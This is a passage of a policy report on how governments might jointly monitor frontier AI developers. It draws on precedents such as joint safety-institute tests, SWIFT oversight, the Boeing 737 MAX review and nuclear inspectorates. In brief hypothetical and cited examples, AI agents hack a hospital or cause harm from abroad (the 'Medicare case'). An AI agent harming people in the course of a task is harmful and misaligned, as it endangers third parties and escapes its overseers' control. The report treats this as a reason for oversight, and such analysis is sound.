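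No one has measured these probabilities for AI. Nuclear inspections have a much longer history, but *How Well Will the IAEA Be Able To Safeguard More Nuclear Materials* (Roberts, 2012) still recommended that the IAEA develop clearer measures of how well its safeguards perform.

### When sources are not independent

Governments often get their information from the same sources. Members of the Five Eyes exchange intercepts, several countries may buy pictures from one satellite company, and all of them may read the same report by a developer. Originator control can hide this overlap, because a government that receives two reports that don't name their sources may not realise that both came from one informant.

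A rule that requires agreement can fail when governments share sources. Suppose two of the three governments unknowingly rely on the same source, while the third has its own. Whenever the shared source is wrong, both governments raise a false alarm, which satisfies the two-of-three rule. The false alarm rate rises from 0.7 per cent to 5 per cent, while members believe they have independent confirmation.

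Governments with completely separate sources can still miss the same violation if it is well hidden. Suppose half of all secret training runs are in conspicuous buildings, where each government has a 70 per cent chance of finding them, and half are in disguised buildings, where the chance is 10 per cent. Each government then detects 40 per cent of runs overall. Three governments pooling their findings would detect about 62 per cent, compared with 78 per cent if every run were equally hard to find. A developer that knows which buildings are hard to find will choose one of those, and the three governments together will then have only a 27 per cent chance of detecting the run.

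Adding a different kind of evidence may help more than adding another government. A building hidden from one satellite is probably hidden from others, but an employee may report it, or a sales record may show where the chips went. In North Korea, the chemical samples and the satellite pictures supported each other because the same trick could not easily have made both misleading.

A monitoring body should therefore ask where each piece of evidence came from before it counts how many governments agree. A small confidential staff could check the sources without revealing them to the members. If a supplier won't tell the staff where its evidence came from, the staff could treat its report as a lead, not as independent confirmation.

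### Joint tests by safety institutes

Safety institutes can check one another more directly than intelligence services can, because several of them can test the same model. In 2024, ten members formed what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States (UK AISI, 2026). Britain coordinates the network, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*.

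The network ran its first joint test in November 2024, when the American, British and Singaporean institutes examined Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone could download. They found that small differences in how they ran a test could change the results.

The next exercise, in February 2025, examined whether models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, with six other participants, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The institutes tested two downloadable models in ten languages. The safeguards varied in strength by language and type of harm, and human reviewers sometimes disagreed with the AI models that graded the answers. An institute that tested only in English, or relied only on automatic grading, could therefore have reached a different conclusion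 about the same model.

The third exercise tested AI agents. Its results, published in July 2025, seem to be the most recent. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to the same department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The EU AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The institutes used both downloadable and closed models, and focused more on problems with the testing methods than on comparing the models.

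UK AISI names nine participants, not including the United States. Japan AISI's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise* mentions ten countries but does not name them. If the UK list is complete, the United States, where most frontier developers are based, did not take part.

An agent's test score depends heavily on how the test is run. Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of completing a hacking task on each attempt. An institute that allows one attempt will report a success rate of about 20 per cent. If the attempts are independent, an institute that allows ten and counts any success will report about 89 per cent. Both results are correct, but a minister who saw only the two scores might think one institute had made a mistake. More time, better tools or different instructions can cause similar differences in scores.

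Agreeing on a method would make scores easier to compare, but it would also make the institutes less independent. If they all use the same faulty software, they may all report the same wrong answer. The institutes could share some tasks to check that their methods agree and keep others private. Private tasks would also make it harder for a developer to train a model to pass the tests.

An institute can easily repeat another institute's test on a downloadable model, but for an unreleased model it needs the consent of the developer and probably of the developer's home government. Jackson (2024) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the American institute planned to work with its British counterpart, AISI, on safety feedback to the two companies. That was in August 2024. By September 2026 the White House wanted AISI to wait until American agencies had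 finished.

The British testers can test a model after the Americans without compromising the second test, as long as they haven't seen the American results. If they have, they may look less carefully for problems the Americans didn't find. To prevent this, each institute could send the others a hash of its full report before any of them reveals its findings. No institute could then adjust its report to match the others without changing the hash, and one that withheld its report couldn't pretend it had never written one.

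## How several governments oversee SWIFT and aircraft certification

Central banks from eleven countries jointly oversee SWIFT, the company that carries payment messages between banks. Aviation regulators accept much of one another's work on certifying aircraft. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, nine foreign authorities examined how the American regulator had approved the plane. These cases are the nearest precedents for joint oversight of AI developers because failures at SWIFT or Boeing can do serious harm in countries that have little authority over either company.

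### A lead overseer for SWIFT

SWIFT connects more than 11,500 institutions in over 200 countries, though it holds no money itself. About every three days, it carries payments equal in value to the world's annual output, so a long breakdown would disrupt payments almost everywhere. *Verslag van de eerste lezing* (Vermeersch and Piedboeuf, 2025) reports that SWIFT's general counsel gave these figures to a Belgian parliamentary committee in 2025.

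SWIFT is headquartered in La Hulpe, near Brussels, so the National Bank of Belgium acts as lead overseer. A dedicated team there monitors the company daily and passes information to the other central banks. Financial Forum's *Swift cooperative oversight group operational risks high-level expectations (HLE)*, by the head of that team, describes how those banks take part. Their experts do technical fieldwork in one group, and senior officials set strategy in another. A third group takes the conclusions to SWIFT's board and managers. A wider forum keeps more central banks informed, and SWIFT lists 15 of these, including the central banks of China, India and Russia.

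The overseers typically see board papers, security audits and incident reports. SWIFT also helps them find internal documents relevant to a question, so they depend partly on the company to tell them which documents exist.

The National Bank of Belgium, the lead overseer, has a protocol with SWIFT and a separate memorandum of understanding with each of its eleven partner central banks. All of these documents contain confidentiality terms. This arrangement takes 11 agreements among the twelve banks, instead of the 66 needed if every pair had its own, and gives SWIFT a single main contact. The lead overseer could withhold information from its partners, but they have some protection because their own experts do part of the technical work and can question SWIFT's staff.

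For more than 25 years, the central banks overseeing SWIFT relied mainly on what central bankers call "moral suasion". They made recommendations and expected SWIFT to follow them, but could not fine it. SWIFT had good reason to follow them because it is a cooperative owned by its users, mostly banks, and the overseers supervise many of those banks or lend to them.

Even close oversight of SWIFT could miss weaknesses in its customers' security. In February 2016 thieves broke into the computers of Bangladesh's central bank and sent false payment orders through SWIFT. They stole $81 million from the bank's account in New York without breaking into SWIFT's own network. SWIFT then set up a programme of security rules for its customers, which the wider forum of central banks now discusses. Overseers of an AI developer could similarly miss problems if they examined the company but ignored how its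 customers used its models.

In April 2025, Belgium's parliament passed a law to back this persuasion with legal force. Koen Van den Heuvel, the member of parliament who proposed it, argued in *Wetsvoorstel houdende het toezicht op aanbieders van financiële berichtendiensten* (2024) that voluntary oversight had reached its limits for some financial infrastructures and could not always secure compliance. He did not accuse SWIFT of disobedience, and SWIFT's general counsel told the committee that the law was not a response to any recent event. Goret and de Guzman (2025), in *The 2025 financial and market infrastructures and payment services report*, attribute the change to SWIFT's use of new technology, its expansion into competitive services, and a less stable political and regulatory environment. They expected the National Bank to designate SWIFT under the law in 2026, after which all of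 the law's requirements would apply to it.

The committee's final text of the Belgian Chamber of Representatives' *Wetsvoorstel houdende het toezicht op aanbieders van financiële berichtendiensten* (2025) allows the National Bank to inspect SWIFT's premises and copy its records. If SWIFT does not correct a serious problem in time, the bank can suspend its business or replace its managers. The bank can also fine SWIFT up to 10 per cent of annual net turnover.

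The partners get none of these powers. The National Bank may share confidential information with them under certain conditions, and must consult them before it issues general guidance or rules under the law. Their cooperation agreements with it remain non-binding. The Federal Reserve, for example, still has to persuade Belgium to act. The partners have apparently accepted this because the overseers work by consensus and wanted to agree on the law's content before it went to parliament.

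Vermeersch and Piedboeuf record that the bill's sponsors prepared it with the National Bank and the management of SWIFT, the only company it would affect. One committee member wondered who had really written it. A company's help can make technical rules workable, but a parliament that accepts it needs its own experts who can tell when the company has weakened a rule.

### Europeans inside the US Treasury

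The central banks' confidentiality rules also helped hide a dispute. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury began using subpoenas to obtain SWIFT messages from the company's data centre in Virginia, to trace terrorist funding. SWIFT told its overseers in 2002. They decided that the matter fell outside their task because it did not affect financial stability, and they kept it confidential. Most Europeans learned of it only when American newspapers reported it in June 2006.

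The overseers had interpreted their task narrowly, but their decision left Europe's data protection authorities uninformed for four years. An AI monitoring group with a narrow task could make the same mistake. For instance, inspectors checking a limit on training might discover that a developer's AI agents had hacked a hospital. The governments' agreement would need to state which authorities the inspectors could tell.

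Europe's bargaining position improved when SWIFT changed where it stored its data. Until the end of 2009, SWIFT kept a copy of its messages in the United States. It then began storing messages between European customers only in the Netherlands and Switzerland, where an American subpoena could not easily reach them. The European Parliament rejected a first agreement on American access in February 2010 and accepted a second in July, after negotiators had added safeguards. The second agreement took effect on 1 August 2010, according to the European Commission's *On the joint review of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022).

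Under the agreement, the Treasury gets data in four steps:

1. The Treasury sends SWIFT a request for certain categories of messages, explains why it needs them to fight terrorism, and gives a copy to Europol, the EU's police agency.
2. Europol checks that the request is justified and as narrow as possible. SWIFT may not send the data until Europol has approved.
3. SWIFT sends the messages in bulk, and the Treasury stores them separately from its other data.
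4. To search them, an analyst must first record evidence that the person concerned has a link to terrorism.

Independent overseers can examine every search as it happens or afterwards, ask for a better justification, and block a search that appears to break the rules. SWIFT employs some of these overseers, and the European Commission appoints another, who works inside the US Treasury. The United States must approve the Commission's choice and grant a security clearance, so it could keep out someone it distrusted or merely found inconvenient.

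Few governments let a foreign appointee stop their own officials during an intelligence programme. The power to stop a search of SWIFT data goes further than the powers of METR's evaluators at Anthropic, who cannot halt a training run. It is workable because each search is separate and has a written reason, which an overseer can read and judge in minutes.

Europol's check worked less well at first. The body that supervised Europol's handling of personal data inspected the arrangement in November 2010. It reported the following March that the written requests were too general and abstract for anyone to judge whether the data were necessary. Europol had approved all of them. American officials had explained some points orally, on condition that Europol's staff took no notes, so the supervisors could not check whether the explanations were adequate. In March 2012, they reported progress.

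The design caused part of the problem. SWIFT supplied the data in bulk, so requests specified message types and regions rather than named suspects. Europol also receives leads from the American programme, which gives it a reason to want the transfers to continue. A safety institute could face a similar conflict of interest if it had to judge whether a developer's secrecy was justified while depending on that developer for early access to models.

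EU and American officials also conduct regular joint reviews at the Treasury to check whether both sides are following the agreement. They have to examine a representative and random sample of searches, according to the European Parliament's summary of one review. They also question the overseers and weigh the value of the data against the intrusion on privacy. A low number of blocked searches could mean either that analysts were careful or that overseers were lenient, and examining a sample helps reviewers tell which.

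The reviewers also face limits. They need security clearances and must sign non-disclosure agreements. In the 2012 review they watched the programme operate and talked to its auditor, but did not check the system's logs themselves. In 2022 the European Commission was "overall satisfied" after checking a random sample of requests and searches, though its evidence also included explanations from the Treasury, the agency under review.

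The agreement faced a harder test in September 2013, when documents from Edward Snowden suggested that the NSA was also spying on SWIFT outside the agreement. The next month, the European Parliament voted 280 to 254 to call for suspending the agreement, but it had no power to order this. The Commission asked Washington for an explanation and said in November that it had found no breach. It relied largely on written American assurances.

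The Commission's overseer could not have settled the question, because that official watches the searches the Treasury makes of data obtained under the agreement and would not see an NSA operation against a bank's computers. In 2017 hackers published files that appeared to show that the NSA had broken into EastNets, a company in Dubai that connects banks to SWIFT. EastNets denied the break-in. If the files were genuine, the Treasury's safeguards had put one large programme under supervision but had not ended American spying on SWIFT traffic.

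The EU kept the agreement anyway, partly because its own police benefit. The programme produced more than 58,000 leads for member states' investigations between 2019 and 2021, according to Agence Europe's *Terrorist Finance Tracking, Commission “broadly” satisfied with EU-US agreement*. That figure doesn't show how many leads resulted in convictions, and the reviews use evidence from the Treasury and Europol, which both want the programme to continue. Still, each side would lose something if the programme ended, which gives the United States a reason to tolerate a European official in the Treasury.

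### The review of the Boeing 737 MAX

The country where an aircraft is designed certifies it first, and other countries then *validate* the certificate so that they don't repeat years of work. Their regulators look closely at features that are new or raise particular safety concerns, and accept most of the rest under agreements with the first country's regulator. When the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) validated the 737 MAX in 2017, it relied on much of the work of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had delegated many of its checks to Boeing employees.

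Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a system called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, the EU did so a day later, and the FAA did not until 13 March, three days after the crash. Foreign governments had let the aircraft fly because they trusted the FAA, but each kept the power to ground it.

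In April 2019 the FAA invited other authorities to review how it had certified the Boeing 737 MAX's automated flight controls. The Joint Authorities Technical Review included experts from NASA, the FAA itself, and the aviation authorities of Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, Indonesia, Japan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Christopher Hart, a former chairman of the US accident investigation board, led the review. The FAA did not ask it to decide when the aircraft could fly again.

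The reviewers reported in October and made twelve recommendations. They found that Boeing had never presented MCAS to the FAA as one complete system. Information about it was scattered among documents and reached separate groups of officials. During development, Boeing had increased the amount MCAS could move the horizontal tail at one time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but had not updated all the certification documents. The FAA therefore did not understand the system well enough to assess it independently. The reviewers thought that a fully informed FAA would probably have examined this new use of the tail more closely.

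They also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who did checks on the FAA's behalf. Boeing wanted the aircraft approved quickly, while the FAA office supervising these employees had limited staff. Another weakness was that Boeing had certified the MAX as a modification of a 1960s design. Officials had concentrated on what was new, which made it easy to miss how the changes worked together with older parts of the aircraft.

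Foreign regulators had thus relied on an FAA that itself lacked full information. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived FAA officials about MCAS. The separate national approvals therefore depended largely on the FAA's review, which depended partly on what Boeing chose to disclose. The same could happen if Australia and Japan accepted an American assessment of an AI model, and that assessment consisted mostly of the developer's own tests.

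Even with the review, other regulators did not automatically accept the FAA's judgment. EASA told the FAA in spring 2019 that it would examine Boeing's changes itself, and it also studied the wider design. The FAA allowed the aircraft to fly again in November 2020. EASA did so in January 2021, and airlines in China did not resume commercial flights until 2023. Congress acted on some of the criticism in December 2020, when it passed a law that gave the FAA more control over the manufacturers' employees who certify aircraft on its behalf and required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems.

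### What carries over to AI developers

The lead-overseer model would suit AI developers in some respects. The home government's testing body could deal with each company, and experts from partner governments could join the technical work and sign the same confidentiality terms. For OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the lead would presumably be the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Smaller countries could take part with only one or two specialists.

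Belgium has more reason to share with its partners than the United States does. Van den Heuvel told the committee that the National Bank would keep consulting its partners so that SWIFT stayed anchored in Belgium. If the other central banks lost confidence, they might press for SWIFT to move or for a rival network. A partner government unhappy with American oversight could not plausibly persuade OpenAI to leave the United States, so partners would want written rights to information.

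Central banks also share a dependence on SWIFT that has no exact equivalent in AI. SWIFT has few close competitors, and no large economy can do without international payments. A bank or ministry that uses one company's AI model can often switch to another's, so governments do not all depend on the same developer. Competition also makes disclosure riskier for AI developers. A rival could immediately use a frontier developer's secrets, whereas SWIFT's value lies mostly in the number of banks it connects, which a foreign official could not copy by reading its board papers.

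Technology changes more slowly in payments and aviation than in frontier AI. SWIFT's overseers wrote their main expectations in 2007 and were still using them in 2025. Certification of the 737 MAX took about five years, even though it was a modified older aircraft, and European regulators grounded it for 22 months after the second crash. In September 2026, by contrast, OpenAI launched two models in one day. A monitoring group could not negotiate new terms for each model, so it would have to agree beforehand on lasting rules about access, records and incident reports, and let its technical staff update the tests.

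The power to block individual searches would also need changing. Overseers at the Treasury can read an analyst's reasons before a search, but no official could approve each of the billions of runs in which OpenAI trains its models. A partner's representative could instead review a few important decisions, such as starting an unusually large training run or giving an experimental agent access to the open internet. The developer would have to write down its reasons before each decision and keep a log that the representative could compare with what happened. An American administration would probably resist giving a foreign appointee a veto. The right to see the reasons and object in writing might be easier to obtain.

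Partner governments would need something to offer or withhold. The EU got its overseer because the US Treasury wanted data stored in Europe, and the FAA needed other regulators' confidence before the MAX could fly abroad again. Countries can protect themselves well from a dangerous aircraft by refusing it entry to their airspace, but an AI agent can harm them from a data centre abroad, as in the Medicare case.

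A review like that of the 737 MAX may be the easiest of these arrangements to copy, because it needs no treaty and ends when its report is finished. After a serious incident, the home government could invite experts from several countries to examine one model and the checks it had passed, under an independent chair who could publish the findings. The home government would be more likely to do this if those countries had already suspended the developer's products in their own ministries and public services. The developer would then need those countries' agreement to regain them as customers, much as Boeing needed foreign regulators to let its aircraft fly.

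## Inspection among partners in Western Europe and South America

In three other arrangements, governments agreed to let one another's officials into arms factories, military depots or nuclear plants. This demanded more of them than SWIFT oversight demands of the central banks involved, which did not have to open their own countries' companies to Belgian inspectors in return. The Agency for the Control of Armaments checked the weapons of allies in the Western European Union (WEU), chiefly West Germany's. Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, inspects civil nuclear sites in every EU country. Brazil and Argentina, once rivals with secret nuclear programmes, inspect each other's plants.

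### Allies checking West Germany's weapons

By 1954 the United States and Britain wanted West German troops to help defend Western Europe against the Soviet Union. France, which Germany had occupied ten years earlier, feared a new German army. In August the French parliament rejected a plan for a common European army that would have absorbed the German troops, and in October the governments agreed on a substitute. West Germany would join NATO with an army of its own and regain most of its sovereignty. In return, it promised not to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, long-range missiles, large warships or strategic bombers on its territory. Britain promised to keep four divisions and an air force on the continent.

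Britain, France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg joined the WEU. Raflik explains in *Arms control* that all seven accepted the new agency's authority so that it could watch West Germany without singling that country out.

*From Versailles to Baghdad*, a study by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) of arms limits on defeated countries, describes how the Western European Union's arms control agency worked. Every year the agency asked governments how many weapons they held, made and bought. Its staff of about 50 compared the answers with defence budgets, NATO's figures, trade journals and advertisements. Inspectors, usually in teams of three, then visited depots and factories to check the records and count the weapons. Governments normally got at least five working days' notice. The Western European Union's *Activités de l'Agence pour le contrôle des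 armements de l'UEO* (1972) counts 468 of these checks from 1966 to 1971, an average of 78 a year.

Large parts of the members' forces were exempt. The agency could not inspect anything in Britain, and it could visit forces under NATO command only together with NATO officials. Britain also claimed that its nuclear stores on the continent were NATO facilities, which only NATO could inspect.

France claimed the most important exemption. Under the 1954 agreement, if a continental member began producing nuclear weapons, the WEU Council would decide by majority vote how many that member could keep on the continent. France tested its first bomb in 1960 but never accepted such a limit. According to CVCE's *Armaments control*, a collection of archive documents, the French ambassador argued in 1961 that the United States also kept nuclear weapons on the continent, outside WEU's control. He had a point,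 but France also tried to stop the agency from preparing for nuclear inspections. In 1959 it opposed hiring a nuclear expert, and the agency still had none when it reported on its work for 1967.

The French exemption later extended from warheads to the equipment around them. In 1975 inspectors at a French factory asked to see the Pluton, a short-range missile that carried a nuclear warhead, and were refused. According to CVCE, the agency complained in 1979 that France was keeping inspectors out of a unit with such missiles, although inspectors regularly checked similar equipment in other countries.

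West Germany's promise also had a gap, because it covered only weapons made on German soil. In November 1957 France, West Germany and Italy secretly agreed to cooperate on military technology, including nuclear technology, and told WEU only afterwards. The nuclear part did not go ahead after Charles de Gaulle returned to power in France the next year. An AI developer could use a similar gap by training a forbidden model in a country outside the agreement.

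### Private factories and the missing French signature

The agency never gained a firm legal right to enter private factories. The 1954 agreement had promised companies legal protection against abuses by inspectors, and to provide it the seven governments signed Western European Union's *Convention on the WEU Agency for the Control of Armaments* (1957). The convention creates a tribunal of three judges that can compensate companies and order inspectors to return wrongly taken documents. If a company keeps inspectors out, the tribunal's president can order it to let them in, and the national authorities must enforce the order.

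All seven countries had to ratify the treaty before it took effect. Six did so between 1960 and 1966, but France only signed it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention concerning measures to be taken by member States*. The treaty therefore did not take effect, and inspectors had to ask private companies for permission.

In 1961 Edward Heath, a British minister, told Parliament that no factory had ever refused an inspection (Hansard (1961), the official record of debates). This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because inspectors who need consent may avoid asking for things a company would refuse. After trial visits to factories in France in 1958, the agency reported that relations had been very friendly, but only because it had accepted the limits the French authorities imposed.

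Raflik credits the agency with restoring trust between France and West Germany. The agency's contribution is hard to judge because West Germany built up its army more slowly than its allies had expected, so it had little reason to cheat. UNIDIR thinks the inspections worked mainly because West Germany wanted to prove it was keeping its promises.

In the 1970s, West Germany became less willing to accept the restrictions on its weapons. Its shipyards needed export orders and lost some large warship contracts to neighbouring countries, and the restrictions now seemed to protect its allies' industries. The Western European Union (WEU) lifted the limits on warships in 1980 and the remaining limits on conventional weapons in 1984, and it ended its checks on conventional stocks by 1986.

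### Euratom's powers over companies

The six continental members of WEU founded Euratom in 1958 to develop nuclear power together. Each hoped for a secure supply of uranium. France and the smaller countries could also see what West Germany's nuclear industry was doing, and West Germany got the same treatment as France in civil nuclear energy. The United States offered reactors and enriched uranium, and agreed to rely largely on Euratom's inspectors instead of sending its own.

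Euratom has the legal powers over companies that the WEU agency lacked. Nuclear companies report directly to the European Commission, which employs the inspectors. An Italian inspector at a German plant acts for the Commission, not Italy. Inspectors have a right of access at all times to the places, records and people they need. If a company refuses, the Commission can ask the president of the EU's Court of Justice for an order, and the president must decide within three days. In urgent cases the Commission can issue the order itself.

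The Commission can also punish a company by warning it, withdrawing financial or technical help, taking away its nuclear material or putting it under outside administration for up to four months. In 1990 it put a fuel factory in Lingen, West Germany, under outside administration after enriched uranium was shipped to the United States without being declared, apparently by mistake.

The inspectors only check that companies use nuclear material as they have declared, mostly by measuring it and comparing the results with the accounts. Euratom's founding treaty does not forbid nuclear weapons, and it exempts from these checks any material that a country is processing for military purposes or has already placed in a military establishment. In practice the exemption has benefited France, and Britain while it was a member.

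A similar exemption would be harder to limit in AI. Inspectors can tell roughly where a civil nuclear programme ends because plutonium in a warhead cannot also be in a power station, whereas an AI developer can supply the same model to the armed forces and the public. If military use exempted the model itself, a home government could remove almost any frontier model from inspection by giving a copy to its defence ministry. An agreement would have to exempt particular military uses instead, and keep the training of the underlying model open to inspection.

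Euratom's most embarrassing failure came in 1968, when a ship left Antwerp for Italy with about 200 tonnes of uranium concentrate that never arrived. The uranium probably went to Israel. Euratom had known of the planned shipment but learned only months later that it was missing, and the public heard nothing until 1977. Its inspectors were good at checking declared material inside plants but had no way to follow a ship. A register of AI chips could fail in the same way if nobody promptly checked that shipments had arrived.

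### Why the IAEA would not rely on Euratom

In the late 1960s, the Non-Proliferation Treaty required countries without nuclear weapons to accept inspections by the IAEA. Euratom's members saw no reason to pay for two sets of inspectors and wanted the IAEA to rely on Euratom's findings. The Soviet Union and others objected that Western Europe would then be inspecting itself.

The IAEA, Euratom and Euratom's members without nuclear weapons reached a compromise in an agreement they signed in 1973. The IAEA takes account of Euratom's work and tries not to repeat it, but makes some measurements itself and reaches its own conclusions. This led to a good deal of duplication. In 1992 the two bodies agreed to share more equipment and laboratory work, and to avoid sending two inspectors where one was enough.

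Safety institutes could divide their work in a similar way. If the EU AI Office tested a model, for example, Japan could accept the routine results and repeat only a random sample of the tests.

### Brazil and Argentina

Brazil and Argentina had more reason than Euratom's members to suspect each other. Military governments in both countries had built nuclear facilities that international inspectors could not visit. Argentina revealed in 1983 that it had secretly learned to enrich uranium, and Brazil revealed in 1987 that it had done so too. Brazil began a covert weapons programme in 1975 and abandoned it in the late 1980s, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005).

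In 1987, after Argentina and Brazil had returned to civilian rule, Argentine President Raúl Alfonsín showed his country's enrichment plant to Brazilian President José Sarney. Sarney hosted him at a Brazilian nuclear site the next year. These visits verified little, but they made the later inspections easier to accept. In 1991 the two governments promised to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and founded a joint inspectorate, the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC).

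The bargain suited both governments. Neither had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they thought unfair to countries without nuclear weapons. ABACC let them reassure each other, avoid the cost of an arms race and get nuclear technology from abroad more easily, without first joining the treaty. Both joined it later in the decade.

ABACC sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentine plants and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones. Most of them work for nuclear organisations in their own countries and inspect for ABACC when it needs them. This keeps the permanent staff small and supplies inspectors who understand the technology. Each inspector also has a personal reason to be thorough, because they are checking a neighbouring country's plants.

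ABACC carried out 119 inspections in 2025, with 98 inspectors and 45 surveillance cameras for 75 facilities. The agency keeps track of 4,780 "significant quantities" of nuclear material. A significant quantity is an IAEA unit for roughly the amount needed to make one bomb, though most of the material would need further processing first. In 2023, ABACC carried out 108 inspections and found no evidence that Argentina or Brazil had broken its commitments, according to its *Annual Report 2023* (2024).

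The members of a two-country inspectorate might agree to overlook each other's violations. The IAEA guards against this under an agreement it signed with ABACC and the two countries in December 1991. Like Euratom, ABACC shares work and equipment with the IAEA, but the IAEA reaches its own conclusions. Officials from both agencies still meet regularly, most recently in Rio de Janeiro on 3 November 2026.

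Submarine fuel is the most sensitive exception. The agreements allow both countries to power submarines with nuclear energy. They provide special procedures for the fuel because ordinary inspections could reveal where a submarine was or how it was built. Brazil is developing a nuclear-powered submarine, and Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, expects this to make ABACC more important, according to World Nuclear News' *Grossi praises Brazil's contributions to nuclear development*.

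### The screened centrifuges at Resende

The most serious dispute over Brazilian inspections was with the IAEA and the United States, not Argentina. In early 2004, Brazil was preparing to open a plant at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro, to enrich uranium for its power stations. The plant used centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at very high speed. When IAEA inspectors arrived, Brazil had hidden the centrifuges behind panels about two metres high, which it refused to remove.

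Brazil said it was protecting a valuable design. Its centrifuges had two magnetic bearings instead of one, and officials reportedly feared that they could not cover these parts in the two hours they would have before an inspection, according to Arms Control Association's *Brazil as Litmus Test*. Carnegie Endowment (2004) countered that the IAEA already inspected ten other centrifuge plants. Some outsiders suspected that Brazil was hiding foreign technology in its design. Washington pressed Brazil for full access because it worried that Iran might demand similar restrictions, according to Los Angeles Times' *Brazil, IAEA Reportedly Reach Pact*.

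Inspectors can learn a lot about an enrichment plant without seeing the centrifuges, by measuring what enters and leaves. Suppose that 1,000 kg of natural uranium goes in, of which 0.711 per cent is uranium-235, the isotope that makes a bomb possible. The plant turns it into 111 kg of reactor fuel with 4 per cent uranium-235 and 889 kg of waste with 0.3 per cent. The amounts of uranium-235 then match:

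1,000 × 0.00711 ≈ (111 × 0.04) + (889 × 0.003) ≈ 7.1 kg.

If the operator secretly removed a kilogram of bomb-grade uranium, which is about 90 per cent uranium-235, the inspectors would find 0.9 kg of uranium-235 missing. But the operator could defeat this check by feeding in undeclared uranium through a hidden pipe and taking the product out through another. The inspectors therefore need to see the pipes around the centrifuges, even if they never see the machines.

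The two sides settled on roughly this basis. Brazil offered to lower the panels enough to show the pipes and gave inspectors limited access on 19 October. IAEA technicians returned in November to check the plant's design. On 25 November the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, announced an agreement in principle. Brazil could keep the bearings in the first part of the plant covered. The plant opened in May 2006 (Morrison, *Brazil's Nuclear Ambitions, Past and Present*). In December 2025 ABACC used it to train six of its own inspectors and six from the IAEA (ABACC, 2025).

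The parties did not publish the full terms, so outsiders cannot judge how much the inspectors gave up. The compromise was possible because the IAEA wanted to know what happened to the uranium, while Brazil wanted to hide how its machines worked. Inspectors could similarly monitor a data centre by measuring power and network traffic from outside the chips.

### What made inspection tolerable

All three inspectorates offered each member something it wanted. West Germany got an army and a place in NATO, Euratom's members expected fuel and technology, and Brazil and Argentina avoided a costly rivalry. These benefits seem to have mattered more than strict equality. West Germany accepted a very unequal arrangement for about thirty years, but pressed for an end to the limits on its production once they began to cost it business. AI developers are commercial competitors, so a similar complaint would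 probably come much sooner if inspections or limits favoured one country's companies.

Reciprocity made inspection feel fair and gave each member a simple way to respond to obstruction. If Brazil keeps Argentine inspectors out of a plant, Argentina can do the same to Brazilians the next day. The threat is believable because Argentina would lose little by carrying it out and needs no vote to do so. The WEU's other members had no such threat against France. West Germany could have stopped cooperating in protest at the French exemption, but it would have lost the trust it was trying to earn.

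Inspectors had the narrow task of counting tanks or measuring uranium. They usually did not need to know how a weapon or a centrifuge worked, so the host had to reveal less. The narrow task also limited what inspectors could find, because they mostly checked sites and materials that the members had declared. The WEU agency could order a visit to a suspicious site that was not on its list, but could not fully inspect it until the site had been added.

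IAEA inspections made the findings of Euratom and ABACC more believable to countries outside them. The WEU had no equivalent outside inspector. Its members were mainly trying to reassure one another, and the Soviet Union had little reason to trust what they said about West Germany.

### Reciprocity when two countries have most of the developers

The United States and China are home to nearly all frontier developers, so most partner governments cannot offer American inspectors a similar company to visit. They could instead offer access to other things that the US government wants to know about. The table below gives some examples.

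| Government | What it could open to other countries' inspectors |
|---|---|
| United States | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and their data centres at home |
| China | DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, their data centres, and Chinese chip factories |
| Taiwan | TSMC's records of advanced chip production |
| South Korea | SK Hynix's and Samsung's records of memory production |
| Netherlands | ASML's records of where its chipmaking machines went |
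| Britain | Google DeepMind's offices in London, and data centres in Britain |
| Australia | Data centres in Australia |

An exchange like this would resemble the WEU bargain, in which members contributed different things. Taiwan and the Netherlands have the most to offer because their records would help the United States trace chips and machines. Australia has much less to offer. But Washington may already be able to get some of these records by pressing the companies or their governments, and would then have little reason to open OpenAI to inspection in return.

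Partners would also have trouble responding if the United States obstructed an inspection. The Netherlands could withhold ASML's records, but that would also hurt the monitoring of China. The United States might therefore end up like France in the WEU, with the right to inspect others while exempting whatever it considered most important. The other members tolerated France's exemption because West Germany was their main concern. An AI agreement with the same exemption would leave out some of the systems partner governments most want to monitor.

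The United States and China, like Brazil and Argentina, could inspect each other on more equal terms, and either could retaliate immediately if the other closed a site. But neither Brazil nor Argentina had a bomb, and their nuclear programmes were at a fairly similar stage. American AI developers are generally ahead of Chinese ones, so with equal access, Chinese inspectors could learn more of value than American ones. Managed access could reduce this difference. The two governments could also start with visits before agreeing on formal inspections, as Alfonsín and Sarney did.

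An agreement between only the United States and China would leave every other government dependent on what those two chose to report. Chile and Uruguay similarly have no inspectors in ABACC, but they belong to the IAEA, which checks the same plants. No outside body has comparable access to AI developers. Britain, Australia and other partner governments would therefore need places on the inspection teams, or an outside inspectorate that also answered to them.

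## Proposed monitoring bodies for AI and how they would decide

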